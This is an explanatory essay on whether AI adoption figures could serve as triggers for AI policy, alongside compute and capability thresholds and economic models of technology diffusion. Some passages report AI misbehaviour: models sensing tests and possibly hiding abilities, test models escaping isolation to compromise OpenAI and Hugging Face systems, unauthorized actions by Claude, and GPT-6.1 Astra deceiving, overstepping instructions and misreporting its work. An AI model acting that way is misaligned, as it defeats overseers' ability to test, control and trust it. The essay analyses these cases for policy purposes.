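# Measuring how fast AI is adopted as a trigger for AI policy

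## What a governance trigger is and what it can watch

A governance trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts a stated policy action when a measured quantity crosses a stated value. Governments have long used such rules in banking, pollution control and flood defense. They are newer in AI policy, where most depend on either the number of computing operations used to train a model or what the model can do in tests. Triggers could instead depend on measures of adoption, such as how many firms and people use AI, how much of their work they do with it, and how much text the models process for them. Whether these measures would make better triggers is an open question. Few people have proposed adoption triggers outright, so most of the arguments for or against them have to come from legal practice, statistics and economics.

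The question arises because a model's capability does not determine how widely it is used. A developer can have a very capable model that almost nobody outside the company uses. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how companies first use AI systems that help build other AI systems internally, and how a good deal of research could become automated before outsiders notice. Meanwhile, a model of modest ability may be part of an app that a billion people open every week. A rule based on test scores catches the capable model but may miss the popular one, and a rule based on user numbers does the reverse. There is a case for both rules, because a single user is enough to misuse a recipe for a pathogen, while slightly bad medical advice matters because of how many people follow it.

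### The parts of a trigger

Climate planners have worked on triggers for longer than AI policymakers have. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes the monitoring behind the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for floods and fresh water. The planners pick a "signpost" to track and set a critical value for it. When the signpost reaches that value, they take it as a signal to start, or at least prepare, the next measure. They also decide who collects each figure. A group of ten experts from Dutch research institutes watches for outside developments and warns when the plan needs action or revision.

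A trigger therefore has four parts: an indicator, a threshold value, an action, and a body that measures and decides. In AI, the large developers' safety policies come closest to having all four. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls their basic form an if-then commitment. For instance, if a model could meaningfully help novices to make and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer adds security, deployment limits and real-time monitoring. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also name the bodies that decide, and commit the companies to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. The weakness of these policies is that the same company measures, decides and acts.

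People disagree about how binding the action should be. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want explicit triggers for *reassessing* plans but distrust "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. But this is a poor guide to what a binding rule would do, because no government had promised to act when a model passed a professional exam. Their better reason is that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee when writing the rule.

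### Four kinds of threshold

The most useful classification of possible indicators comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics whom California's governor asked for advice in September 2024. The report defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more regulatory scrutiny. For example, the Federal Reserve gives extra attention to US banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The report classifies thresholds by what the quantity describes.

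A governance trigger may measure something about the developer, usually headcount or revenue, mostly to spare small firms. US workplace-safety rules, for example, partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. A trigger may also measure the money or computation used to build the model. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set a threshold of $100 million in training cost, and the European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold. The precedent from outside AI for this category is the permit that US law requires of plants emitting 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year, though it fits poorly because emissions are closer to a measure of harm than of resources used. A trigger may measure the model itself, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, much as a laboratory checks that a toy contains no more than 100 parts per million of lead. Or it may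 measure the model's impact after release, such as its number of commercial users. The precedent for this is the EU's extra scrutiny of online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

Adoption measures are a kind of impact measure. Bommasani and colleagues add that the type of use matters as well as the amount, because a model that helps decide who gets a job or a home can do more harm per user than one that drafts birthday messages.

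All of these thresholds determine *who* must comply, while the Dutch triggers determine *when* to act. An adoption figure could do either. The provider of a service that passes 45 million users can take on new duties, but when 40 percent of a country's firms use AI, no particular firm has crossed a threshold, so it is up to the government to act.

### Three tests and a default rule

Bommasani and colleagues suggest three practical checks on any quantity proposed as a trigger. The first is "determination time", the point at which the figure can be known. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, can test a model only once it exists, and can observe its impact only after release. A duty about the choice of training data therefore cannot sensibly depend on a user count, because training is over before the users can be counted. The second check is measurability, which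 covers both how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on how to measure it. The third is whether outsiders can verify the figure. They cite an earlier AI rule in New York that left firms to judge for themselves whether it covered them, and few visibly complied.

Training compute does well on these checks. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, favor it for these reasons, but only as a first filter, because it is an imperfect stand-in for risk. Adoption does much worse because the figure arrives late, people can dispute what counts as a user, and the provider holds the usage logs. For open models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may have no count at all.

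Adoption triggers would be a bad idea judged by the checks alone, but the checks come second to Bommasani and colleagues' default rule, which is to choose the threshold that matches the regulation's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect startups should look at headcount or revenue. One that fears the misuse of a particular ability should look at tests of that ability. One that worries about large-scale disruption from the spread of AI should look at impact, and treat the measurement problems as something to fix. They call impact thresholds "promising" and urge governments to build the monitoring that would make them workable.

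California's later law, the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, instead defines a "large frontier developer" as one that trains models above a technical specification based on compute and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. This combines a compute threshold with a developer threshold and leaves out impact. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against generic developer thresholds because small companies can build very influential models, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek did, and because large companies in other industries can be covered when they are only trying AI out. The compute condition addresses the second problem, but the definition still excludes small firms with powerful models. The California Department of Technology must also consider changes to the definitions over time, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, would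 regard as essential. In its comments on the draft of the California report, LawAI argued that any numerical threshold will become outdated, so lawmakers should make it quick and easy to update.

Sarma and colleagues also match the trigger to its purpose, but along a timeline. They distinguish when a capability first exists, when widely used products include it, and when it has measurable effects on society. Security policy should follow the capability, because a model that can help design dangerous pathogens "is concerning when it exists, not when it is commercially available." Policy on jobs and training can follow observed effects such as job displacement and wage changes. Support for research should not wait for either the capability or its effects.

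Adoption figures measure deployment, the middle stage, and this scheme ties no policy to that stage. That may well be right. If capability tests come early enough for security and labor statistics come early enough for workers, adoption is unnecessary as a trigger. But it is doubtful that labor statistics come early enough. Sarma and colleagues concede that waiting for observed effects assumes disruption spread over years, and that retraining capacity and better unemployment insurance themselves take years of legislative and administrative work. An adoption measure is worth having if it can show early enough that this work needs to begin.

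### Two meanings of diffusion

Writers on AI often call the spread of its use "diffusion". Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 percent the quarter before. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft produces such figures by taking anonymized usage data from its own platforms and scaling it up to whole populations. The estimates are less reliable for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

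The same word also refers to the spread of the ability to build or obtain a capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models how this happens. As training methods improve, reaching a given level of performance takes less computation, so more actors can afford it. Any fixed budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first. In the paper's illustration, a large investor is the first to train a model with some capability X, followed by an actor with a moderate budget and then an individual.

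A survey of AI use would barely register that last step, even if X were the ability to design a weapon and that step were the dangerous one. Conversely, a hundred million people can start using one company's model without anyone new learning to build one. Adoption triggers track how widely AI is used, so they are close to useless for tracking the spread of dangerous know-how.

AI adoption is also an awkward trigger because many governments want more of it. In *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Shiva Goel and Matt Pearl treat slow adoption as the danger and note that China has set a target of 90 percent by 2030. A high adoption rate is not evidence of harm by itself, so a trigger based on it needs some reason to think that harm follows.

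### Leading indicators and warning time

Economists who study recessions classify statistics by when they turn relative to the economy. The Conference Board, a business research group that maintains the main US business cycle indexes, describes three types in its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001). Leading indicators, such as new orders and housing permits, tend to turn before the economy does. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, turn with it. Lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, turn after it.

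To count as leading, a series needs a consistent record of turning early, an economic reason for doing so, and prompt publication, among other things. According to the handbook, no single series fully qualifies. AI adoption has the economic reason, since a system that nobody uses can hardly displace anyone, but it lacks a consistent record of turning early.

Haasnoot and colleagues found a related trade-off in flood planning. Indicators close to the driving force, such as global sea level, often give an earlier and cleaner signal. Indicators of harm, such as flood damage, change for many reasons, but officials find them more persuasive. Adoption is closer to the driving force than unemployment, which is closer to the harm, so adoption would probably change sooner but fewer people would find it convincing.

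How much sooner is a matter of subtraction. In US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-540* (1996), a technical letter on flood warning, the starting point is the time between the beginning of a storm and the moment the river reaches flood stage. The engineers then take away the time needed to observe conditions, gather data, make a forecast and spread the warning. A policy also takes time to carry out, so for a governance trigger the sum becomes

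$$W = T - (d_{\text{measure}} + d_{\text{publish}} + d_{\text{decide}} + d_{\text{act}})$$

where $W$ is the warning time, $T$ is the time from the crossing of the threshold to the harm, and each $d$ is a delay.

In a hypothetical case, layoffs in call centers begin 18 months after the share of call centers using AI passes 40 percent. A survey takes three months to detect the crossing, and publishing the results takes two more. The legislature then debates for six months, and a retraining program takes ten to set up. The delays add up to 21 months, so the warning time is minus three months, meaning the program opens three months after the layoffs start. If the legislature had set the rule in advance, the six months of debate would drop out and the warning time would be plus three months, which is the clearest argument for having a trigger.

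The other way to gain time is to lower the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Dotson and Peters (1990), in *Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning*, calculated how an alarm at an upstream gauge would have performed on a small Nebraska creek that had flooded 16 times in 29 years. Set to go off at 200 cubic feet per second, the alarm would have sounded for all 16 floods but also raised 29 false alarms. It would have given at least half an hour's notice of 69 percent of the floods, though two of the alarms would have come after flooding had begun downstream. At a threshold of about 350 cubic feet per second, seven in ten alarms would have been genuine, but only 53 percent of the floods would have come with half an hour's notice.

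Recession forecasters have met the same problem. A popular rule of thumb treats three straight monthly falls in the Conference Board's leading index as a warning. In 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995 the index fell for three straight months but no recession began within a year, and in 1973 and 1990 the falls began only as the recession did. Waiting for a fourth monthly fall removes two of the false alarms but also misses some real recessions. The Conference Board concludes that it is imprudent to forecast recessions with a simple, inflexible rule. This is awkward for trigger designers, because a trigger is itself a simple rule. Dotson and Peters could test their settings on 16 floods, but AI adoption has no such history yet, so the first threshold written into law will be partly a guess.

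## Capability and compute thresholds, and the harms they suit

AI companies were also guessing when they wrote their first capability thresholds, and they have rewritten them several times since. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company defined levels of capability and listed the safeguards each would require. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later built on company frameworks of this kind.

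### From test to safeguard

These if-then commitments work similarly at each large developer. The company tests new models for dangerous abilities and adds the matching safeguards once the tests can no longer rule an ability out.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds. A model crosses the lower of two weapons thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The higher weapons threshold covers models that could do the work of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists on new kinds of weapon. The other two cover AI that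 could sabotage the organizations relying on it, and AI that automates research.

Anthropic has promised less since February 2026. It now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it commits to the stricter standard only in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

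OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI commits not to release a model rated High without sufficient safeguards. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a coming model called Astra. By September 1, after more tests, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without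 a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra that month with stronger safeguards, less than two months after the first warning. That warning came from internal tests, so it did not depend on anyone outside the company using the model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, works in a similar way. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company also sets lower "alert thresholds" on the tests themselves, which give it time to respond before a model reaches a critical level but also make false alarms more likely.

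### Tests that stop giving answers

A capability threshold is useful only while tests can distinguish models that have the capability from models that lack it. Tests for the automation of AI research are becoming less able to do this. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." The model had saturated most of the automated tests, meaning that its scores were too close to the maximum to be very informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff.

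Anthropic also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize," and it revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the present wording, a model could cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Alternatively, the company could observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. No test of a single model can show such a doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring two normal years of progress, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

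In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company wrote in an amended share prospectus that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." According to a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the earlier document concerns a single model and the decision concerns where the research is going. But in that case, the best-known capability threshold in the industry now depends on a forecast of what models will be able to do.

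Test scores also mean less if a model can tell that it is being tested. During Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes told the testers that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass, and one that hides an ability during tests will seem to lack it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own standard for preventing sabotage, because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

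### What compute thresholds miss

Counting operations avoids these problems, because a model's behavior cannot change how many its training used. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide mechanism, triggered by compute, for halting dangerous training runs. They argue that tests for known dangers miss failures nobody has thought of.

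Two compute thresholds have shaped the law so far. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California's law on frontier AI also uses the 10^26 threshold.

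Developers commonly estimate the figure with a rule of thumb,

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (adjustable values) the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its model V3, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best available, on tests of mathematics and coding. The count also leaves out the work a model does while answering, and reasoning models get much of their ability from exactly that.

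How quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date depends on how fast training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, an ability that once took 10^26 operations will take 10^25 after

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years.}$$

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this and suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. The European Commission can already change the EU figure without a new vote on the whole law. But each reduction brings in more developers, many of them with ordinary models. And if regulators need capability tests to set the compute threshold, they face the same problems with those tests as before. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change the metric itself, not only its value.

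The US federal government has moved from compute toward tests. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes a Trump administration executive order that told agencies to develop a classified set of benchmarks and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then choose to give the government confidential access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Keeping the benchmarks classified makes it harder for a company to train its model to the test, but also prevents anyone outside government from checking where the threshold lies.

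Neither compute nor test scores measure how much a model is used. The EU partly allows for this by letting the Commission also consider user numbers when it designates a model under Annex XIII of the Act. Company frameworks mostly distinguish between stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for example, has separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but public release is a single stage however many people use the model.

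### Harms that grow with use

Whether this omission matters depends on the harm. For some harms, a reasonable first approximation is

$$H = N \times h$$

where $H$ is total harm, $N$ is the number of uses and $h$ is the average harm per use. A capability test can say something about $h$. It cannot say anything about $N$.

Job loss is roughly of this kind. What a model can do limits how many bookkeepers, say, could lose their jobs to it, and adoption shows how close firms have come to that limit. The approximation is crude, because one accounting firm may use the model to clear a backlog while another uses it to stop hiring, so $h$ could be zero in the first firm and large in the second. This variation is a reason to measure what firms use AI for as well as how many use it, but it does not make test scores a better guide to layoffs.

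Over-reliance fits the formula better, and improving the model may hardly reduce the harm. In an invented example, a medical chatbot gives bad advice in 2 percent of answers and users fail to check 40 percent of what they read, so eight answers in a thousand mislead someone. A better version halves the errors to 1 percent, but users come to trust it and leave 75 percent unchecked, so 7.5 answers in a thousand still mislead someone. If the better version also attracts three times as many questions, the total harm is 2.8 times what it was, though a regulator who looked only at the error rate would think things had improved.

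Real estimates of harm per use are starting to appear. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that around 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In a service with a million weekly users, this would be 1,500 people. With 800 million it would be 1.2 million, which is a matter for a health ministry. (Some of these people may be no worse off for it, so this is at best an upper bound on the harm.)

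Dependence on one provider also grows with use, but probably faster than the formula implies. If 60 percent of a country's clinics use AI from six suppliers, an outage at one supplier is a nuisance, and its customers can switch. If those clinics all use the same supplier, an outage cuts them all off at once, and they may have no alternative. The national adoption rate is 60 percent in both cases, so the useful indicator is the share of users who depend on a single provider and how long they would need to replace it. A reach threshold comes closer to measuring this than a national adoption rate does, and a capability threshold does not measure it at all.

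The company frameworks deliberately leave out most harms that accumulate through ordinary use. OpenAI includes a risk in its framework only if the harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy, among other conditions. Job losses that build up over five years would fail that test. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it also stopped tracking persuasion there and left it to other policies. Anthropic restricts its policy to catastrophic risks and handles other concerns through its usage rules and research on social effects. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because it added a threshold for harmful manipulation in 2025. An adoption trigger for these harms would therefore mostly not overlap with existing capability triggers.

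Late information is also less damaging when harm accumulates, because acting late still prevents the harm that has yet to happen. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days after finding that the model had begun to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. Some people had received bad advice by then, but most of the potential harm had not occurred.

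### Harms that need few users or none

A biological weapon needs only one capable user. It would be wrong to conclude that the number of users is irrelevant, though. When Anthropic relaxed part of its security standard in May 2025, it explained that its main weapons scenario involves large numbers of people with access to a model without safeguards. The more people have access, the likelier it is that one of them has both the wish and the means. If each of $n$ users has an independent chance $q$ of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is

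$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in 100 million, the chance is about 1 percent with a million users, 63 percent with 100 million, and over 99.9 percent with a billion.

An adoption trigger still fails because even a 1 percent chance of mass death is far too high. Any sensible threshold would be so close to zero users that it would amount to requiring the safeguards before release. Adoption also measures only how many people have used the model, while the danger comes from everyone who could use it, and that number jumps on the day of release.

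Some accidents happen without any outside users. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one that occurred while the company was testing models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

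Anthropic's August risk report rates catastrophic harm from misaligned models in customers' hands as unlikely compared with harm from their use inside the company. Its thresholds, set out in a table headed "Capability or usage threshold", reflect this view. A model meets the sabotage threshold partly by being "highly relied on" and having extensive access to sensitive assets. This is probably the nearest thing to an adoption trigger in any of the three frameworks, but it has no number. The use in question, like the automation of AI research, is also for now mainly inside AI companies, which public surveys do not cover.

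### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra, but on September 28 it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorized scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done.

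OpenAI had not released the model, so an adoption trigger would have had no public users to count. If OpenAI had released it, a reach threshold of 45 million monthly users, the EU's cutoff for large platforms, would have taken effect only once tens of millions of people were giving tasks to a model that overstepped its instructions and misreported its actions. Testing before release is clearly better than an adoption trigger for this kind of fault.

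The case is weaker evidence for capability thresholds than it looks. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it tended to behave, and did not cite greater ability as a reason. It had already released GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, even though that model had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that observers had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. The episode therefore supports tests before release, including tests that no capability threshold covers. The decision to shelve the model also depended entirely on OpenAI's willingness to act on its own results, and the public heard about it from a newspaper.

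Anthropic has acted at an even earlier stage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Before training, a new model can't be tested and has no users to count, so a rule can depend only on the plans for the model, including its compute, or on what earlier models have done.

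### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks partly resemble biological weapons and partly resemble job loss. A single group with a very capable model could break into a power grid, and OpenAI's Critical level is meant for that case. But much cybercrime consists of many ordinary attacks on badly defended targets. OpenAI describes AI as changing the "speed, scale, and economics" of cybersecurity, and the economics can change even if the attacks don't become more sophisticated.

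A fraud that pays $500 when it succeeds, which is once in a hundred attempts, earns $5 per attempt on average. Nobody would bother if each attempt took $20 of a criminal's time, but if an AI agent can make one for $1, it pays to make as many as possible. The price of an attempt and who can get access have changed, but the success rate has not, so a test of the model's best hacking performance might show nothing new.

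The usual adoption figures would not help much as policy triggers for AI-enabled attacks, because business surveys do not capture criminal use and national adoption rates do not separate it from legitimate use. The price of running a capable model, and whether anyone can download one, are probably better indicators of attack volume. Providers' usage data could be better still for attacks that pass through their services.

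Adoption figures are more useful for tracking defenders than attackers. OpenAI argues that defenders have a brief advantage and that governments should help them find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available. If so, low adoption is the worrying sign. A government could track the share of hospitals and water companies that use AI to find and repair flaws in their software, and release money and technical help if that share is still below, say, half when models with strong hacking abilities become cheap. Such a rule needs measures of both capability and adoption, because either alone would trigger the help at the wrong time.

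### Forecasting use before release

A developer can account for adoption before release by testing a model, estimating the harm per use, and multiplying that estimate by a forecast of the number of uses. This would keep the early timing of capability tests and add the information about expected use that they lack.

This is a good reply, and established companies may find the forecast easy. Kanchwala reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to power ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, within a month. OpenAI could therefore have predicted the model's initial audience quite accurately from those products' existing users. There is also precedent for a trigger that depends on a forecast, since Anthropic's threshold for automated research now depends on one.

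The method is much weaker for newcomers. DeepSeek's chatbot went from obscurity to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within about a week of R1's release in January 2025, which few forecasters would have predicted at the start of that month.

Forecasting what people will do with a model is harder still, as is estimating the harm per use, which often becomes clear only in practice. For example, OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o before release, and the results looked good. Errors in the two estimates multiply, so if each is too low by a factor of three, the expected harm is too low by a factor of nine. If a high forecast brought extra duties, the developer would also have a reason to keep it low.

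A regulator could use adoption figures to check whether a developer's safety assessment still matches how its model is used. It could require the developer to submit a forecast of use along with the safety tests, then compare the forecast with the number of users each quarter. The developer would have to redo the assessment if the number exceeded the forecast by an agreed margin, or if people were using the model mainly for something the developer had not assessed. For example, the rule would apply to a chatbot that its developer assessed as a coding assistant for two million people and that 50 million people now ask about their medication. It would not help against the threat of a biological weapon.

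## How technologies spread and how the speed is measured

Forecasting how many people will use a product requires some idea of how new technologies spread. Economists usually describe the pattern as an S-curve, in which adoption grows slowly at first, speeds up, and levels off once most of the likely adopters have adopted. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to the share of corn acreage that American farmers planted with hybrid seed, which yields more than ordinary seed. Parts of Iowa had 10 percent of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948, according to *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960). Alabama's farmers also took longer than Iowa's to go from 10 to 90 percent.

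### The logistic curve

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic,

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the adoption rate at time $t$. The ceiling $K$ is the level at which adoption settles, and the slope $b$ determines how quickly adoption approaches it. The constant $a$ moves the whole curve earlier or later, so together with $b$ it sets the start. Because the formula never gives exactly zero, Griliches dated the start in each area from the year it reached 10 percent.

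Rearranging the formula turns the curve into a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{P}{K - P} = a + bt$$

When adoption is at 10 percent of its ceiling, the left side is $\ln(1/9)$, or about −2.2. At 90 percent of the ceiling it is $\ln 9$, or about +2.2. The line climbs by $b$ each year, so the time between the two points is

$$\frac{2\ln 9}{b} \approx \frac{4.4}{b}$$

A slope of 1 means 4.4 years and a slope of 0.5 means 8.8. Because the line is straight, two readings are enough to calculate $b$ if $K$ is already known.

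The formula does not explain why anyone adopts. Griliches later described time in his model as "essentially exogenous," meaning that adoption rises simply because years go by. Economists have to look outside the formula to explain why one curve is steeper or higher than another.

### Profit, imitation and outside influence

Griliches himself attributed the differences to profit. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so they added the most bushels per acre where yields were already high. A 15 percent gain adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that produces 50, but only 3 on land that produces 20. Farmers with more acres of corn also gained more in total. The gain per acre and the acres of corn per farm together accounted for much of the difference in slopes and a good part of the difference in ceilings. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota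 and Kansas, adoption leveled off at roughly 30 to 60 percent because hybrid seed was not profitable on the poorer land.

Profit also explained much of the difference in starting dates. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies went first to the regions with the biggest markets. Southern farmers started late partly because nobody was selling them good seed. Some industries are in a similar position with AI. Writing for CSIS, Goel and Pearl argue that AI products outside software development rarely work out of the box, and that factories often need a custom combination of software, hardware and reorganization.

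Edwin Mansfield (1961) put more weight on imitation in his study of how twelve innovations spread among firms in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. In his model, a firm that has not yet adopted an innovation becomes more likely to do so as more of its competitors adopt it, because their experience makes the decision less risky and their success makes waiting more costly. Imitation is faster when an innovation is more profitable and slower when it needs a large investment. Half of the major coal producers had adopted the continuous mining machine within about three years, while the by-product coke oven took about 15 years to reach half of the major pig-iron producers.

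Pure imitation has an obvious gap, which is that somebody has to go first. Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, filled it by letting some people buy without waiting for others. His equation is

$$\frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)} = p + q\,F(t)$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, and $f(t)$ is the rate at which new ones are buying. The left side is therefore the chance that someone who has not yet bought does so now. The coefficient of innovation, $p$, is the part of that chance that does not depend on other buyers and reflects things like advertising. The coefficient of imitation, $q$, measures how much each rise in $F$ adds. A separate number, the size of the market, plays the same role as the ceiling $K$. If $p$ is zero, Bass's equation produces exactly the logistic curve, with $q$ as its slope.

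A small change in $p$ matters a great deal. When $q$ is larger than $p$, sales peak after

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(q/p)}{p + q}$$

The lecture notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give average values of $p$ between 0.0007 and 0.03 and of $q$ between 0.38 and 0.53. With $q$ at 0.4, sales peak after six years if $p$ is 0.03 and after fifteen years if it is 0.001. If a software company adds a free chatbot to an office program with hundreds of millions of users, the chatbot probably has a very high $p$, so its early growth is weak evidence of how strongly people imitate each other.

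Bass's model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well for eleven consumer durables, but he used historical data. Predicting a future peak is harder because early sales look much the same in a small market that is filling quickly as in a large one that is filling slowly.

All of these explanations produce an S-curve, so the shape alone is not enough to tell which is right. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, lists others, including models in which early adopters take the best opportunities and leave less for everyone else. Which explanation is right matters for forecasting. If AI spreads mainly by imitation, last year's slope is a decent guide to next year's. If it spreads mainly because it is profitable, a price cut or a better model can change both the slope and the ceiling within months.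 The second explanation seems closer to the truth for AI at the moment, because the product improves so often.

### How long technologies take to arrive

Economists have also measured the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first adoption in a country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated the average lag at 45 years, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They inferred the arrival date from the shape of each technology's later growth rather than from its first recorded use. Newer technologies arrived faster, and in the 2008 version of the paper they note that this acceleration began long before computers. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation in lags, compared with 18 percent for differences between countries.

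Fink and colleagues extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 117 years for textile spindles, 51 for telephones, 14 for PCs, 6 for the internet and only 2 for 4G mobile networks. These figures are not comparable enough to conclude that the lag for AI will be close to zero. The 4G figure is based on how many people live within range of a network, and many of them may not own a phone that can use it. Electric cars have a lag of 37 years because it is measured from a prototype that General Motors displayed in 1973. The lag for AI would be about 70 years if measured from the research programs of the 1950s, but almost zero if measured from ChatGPT.

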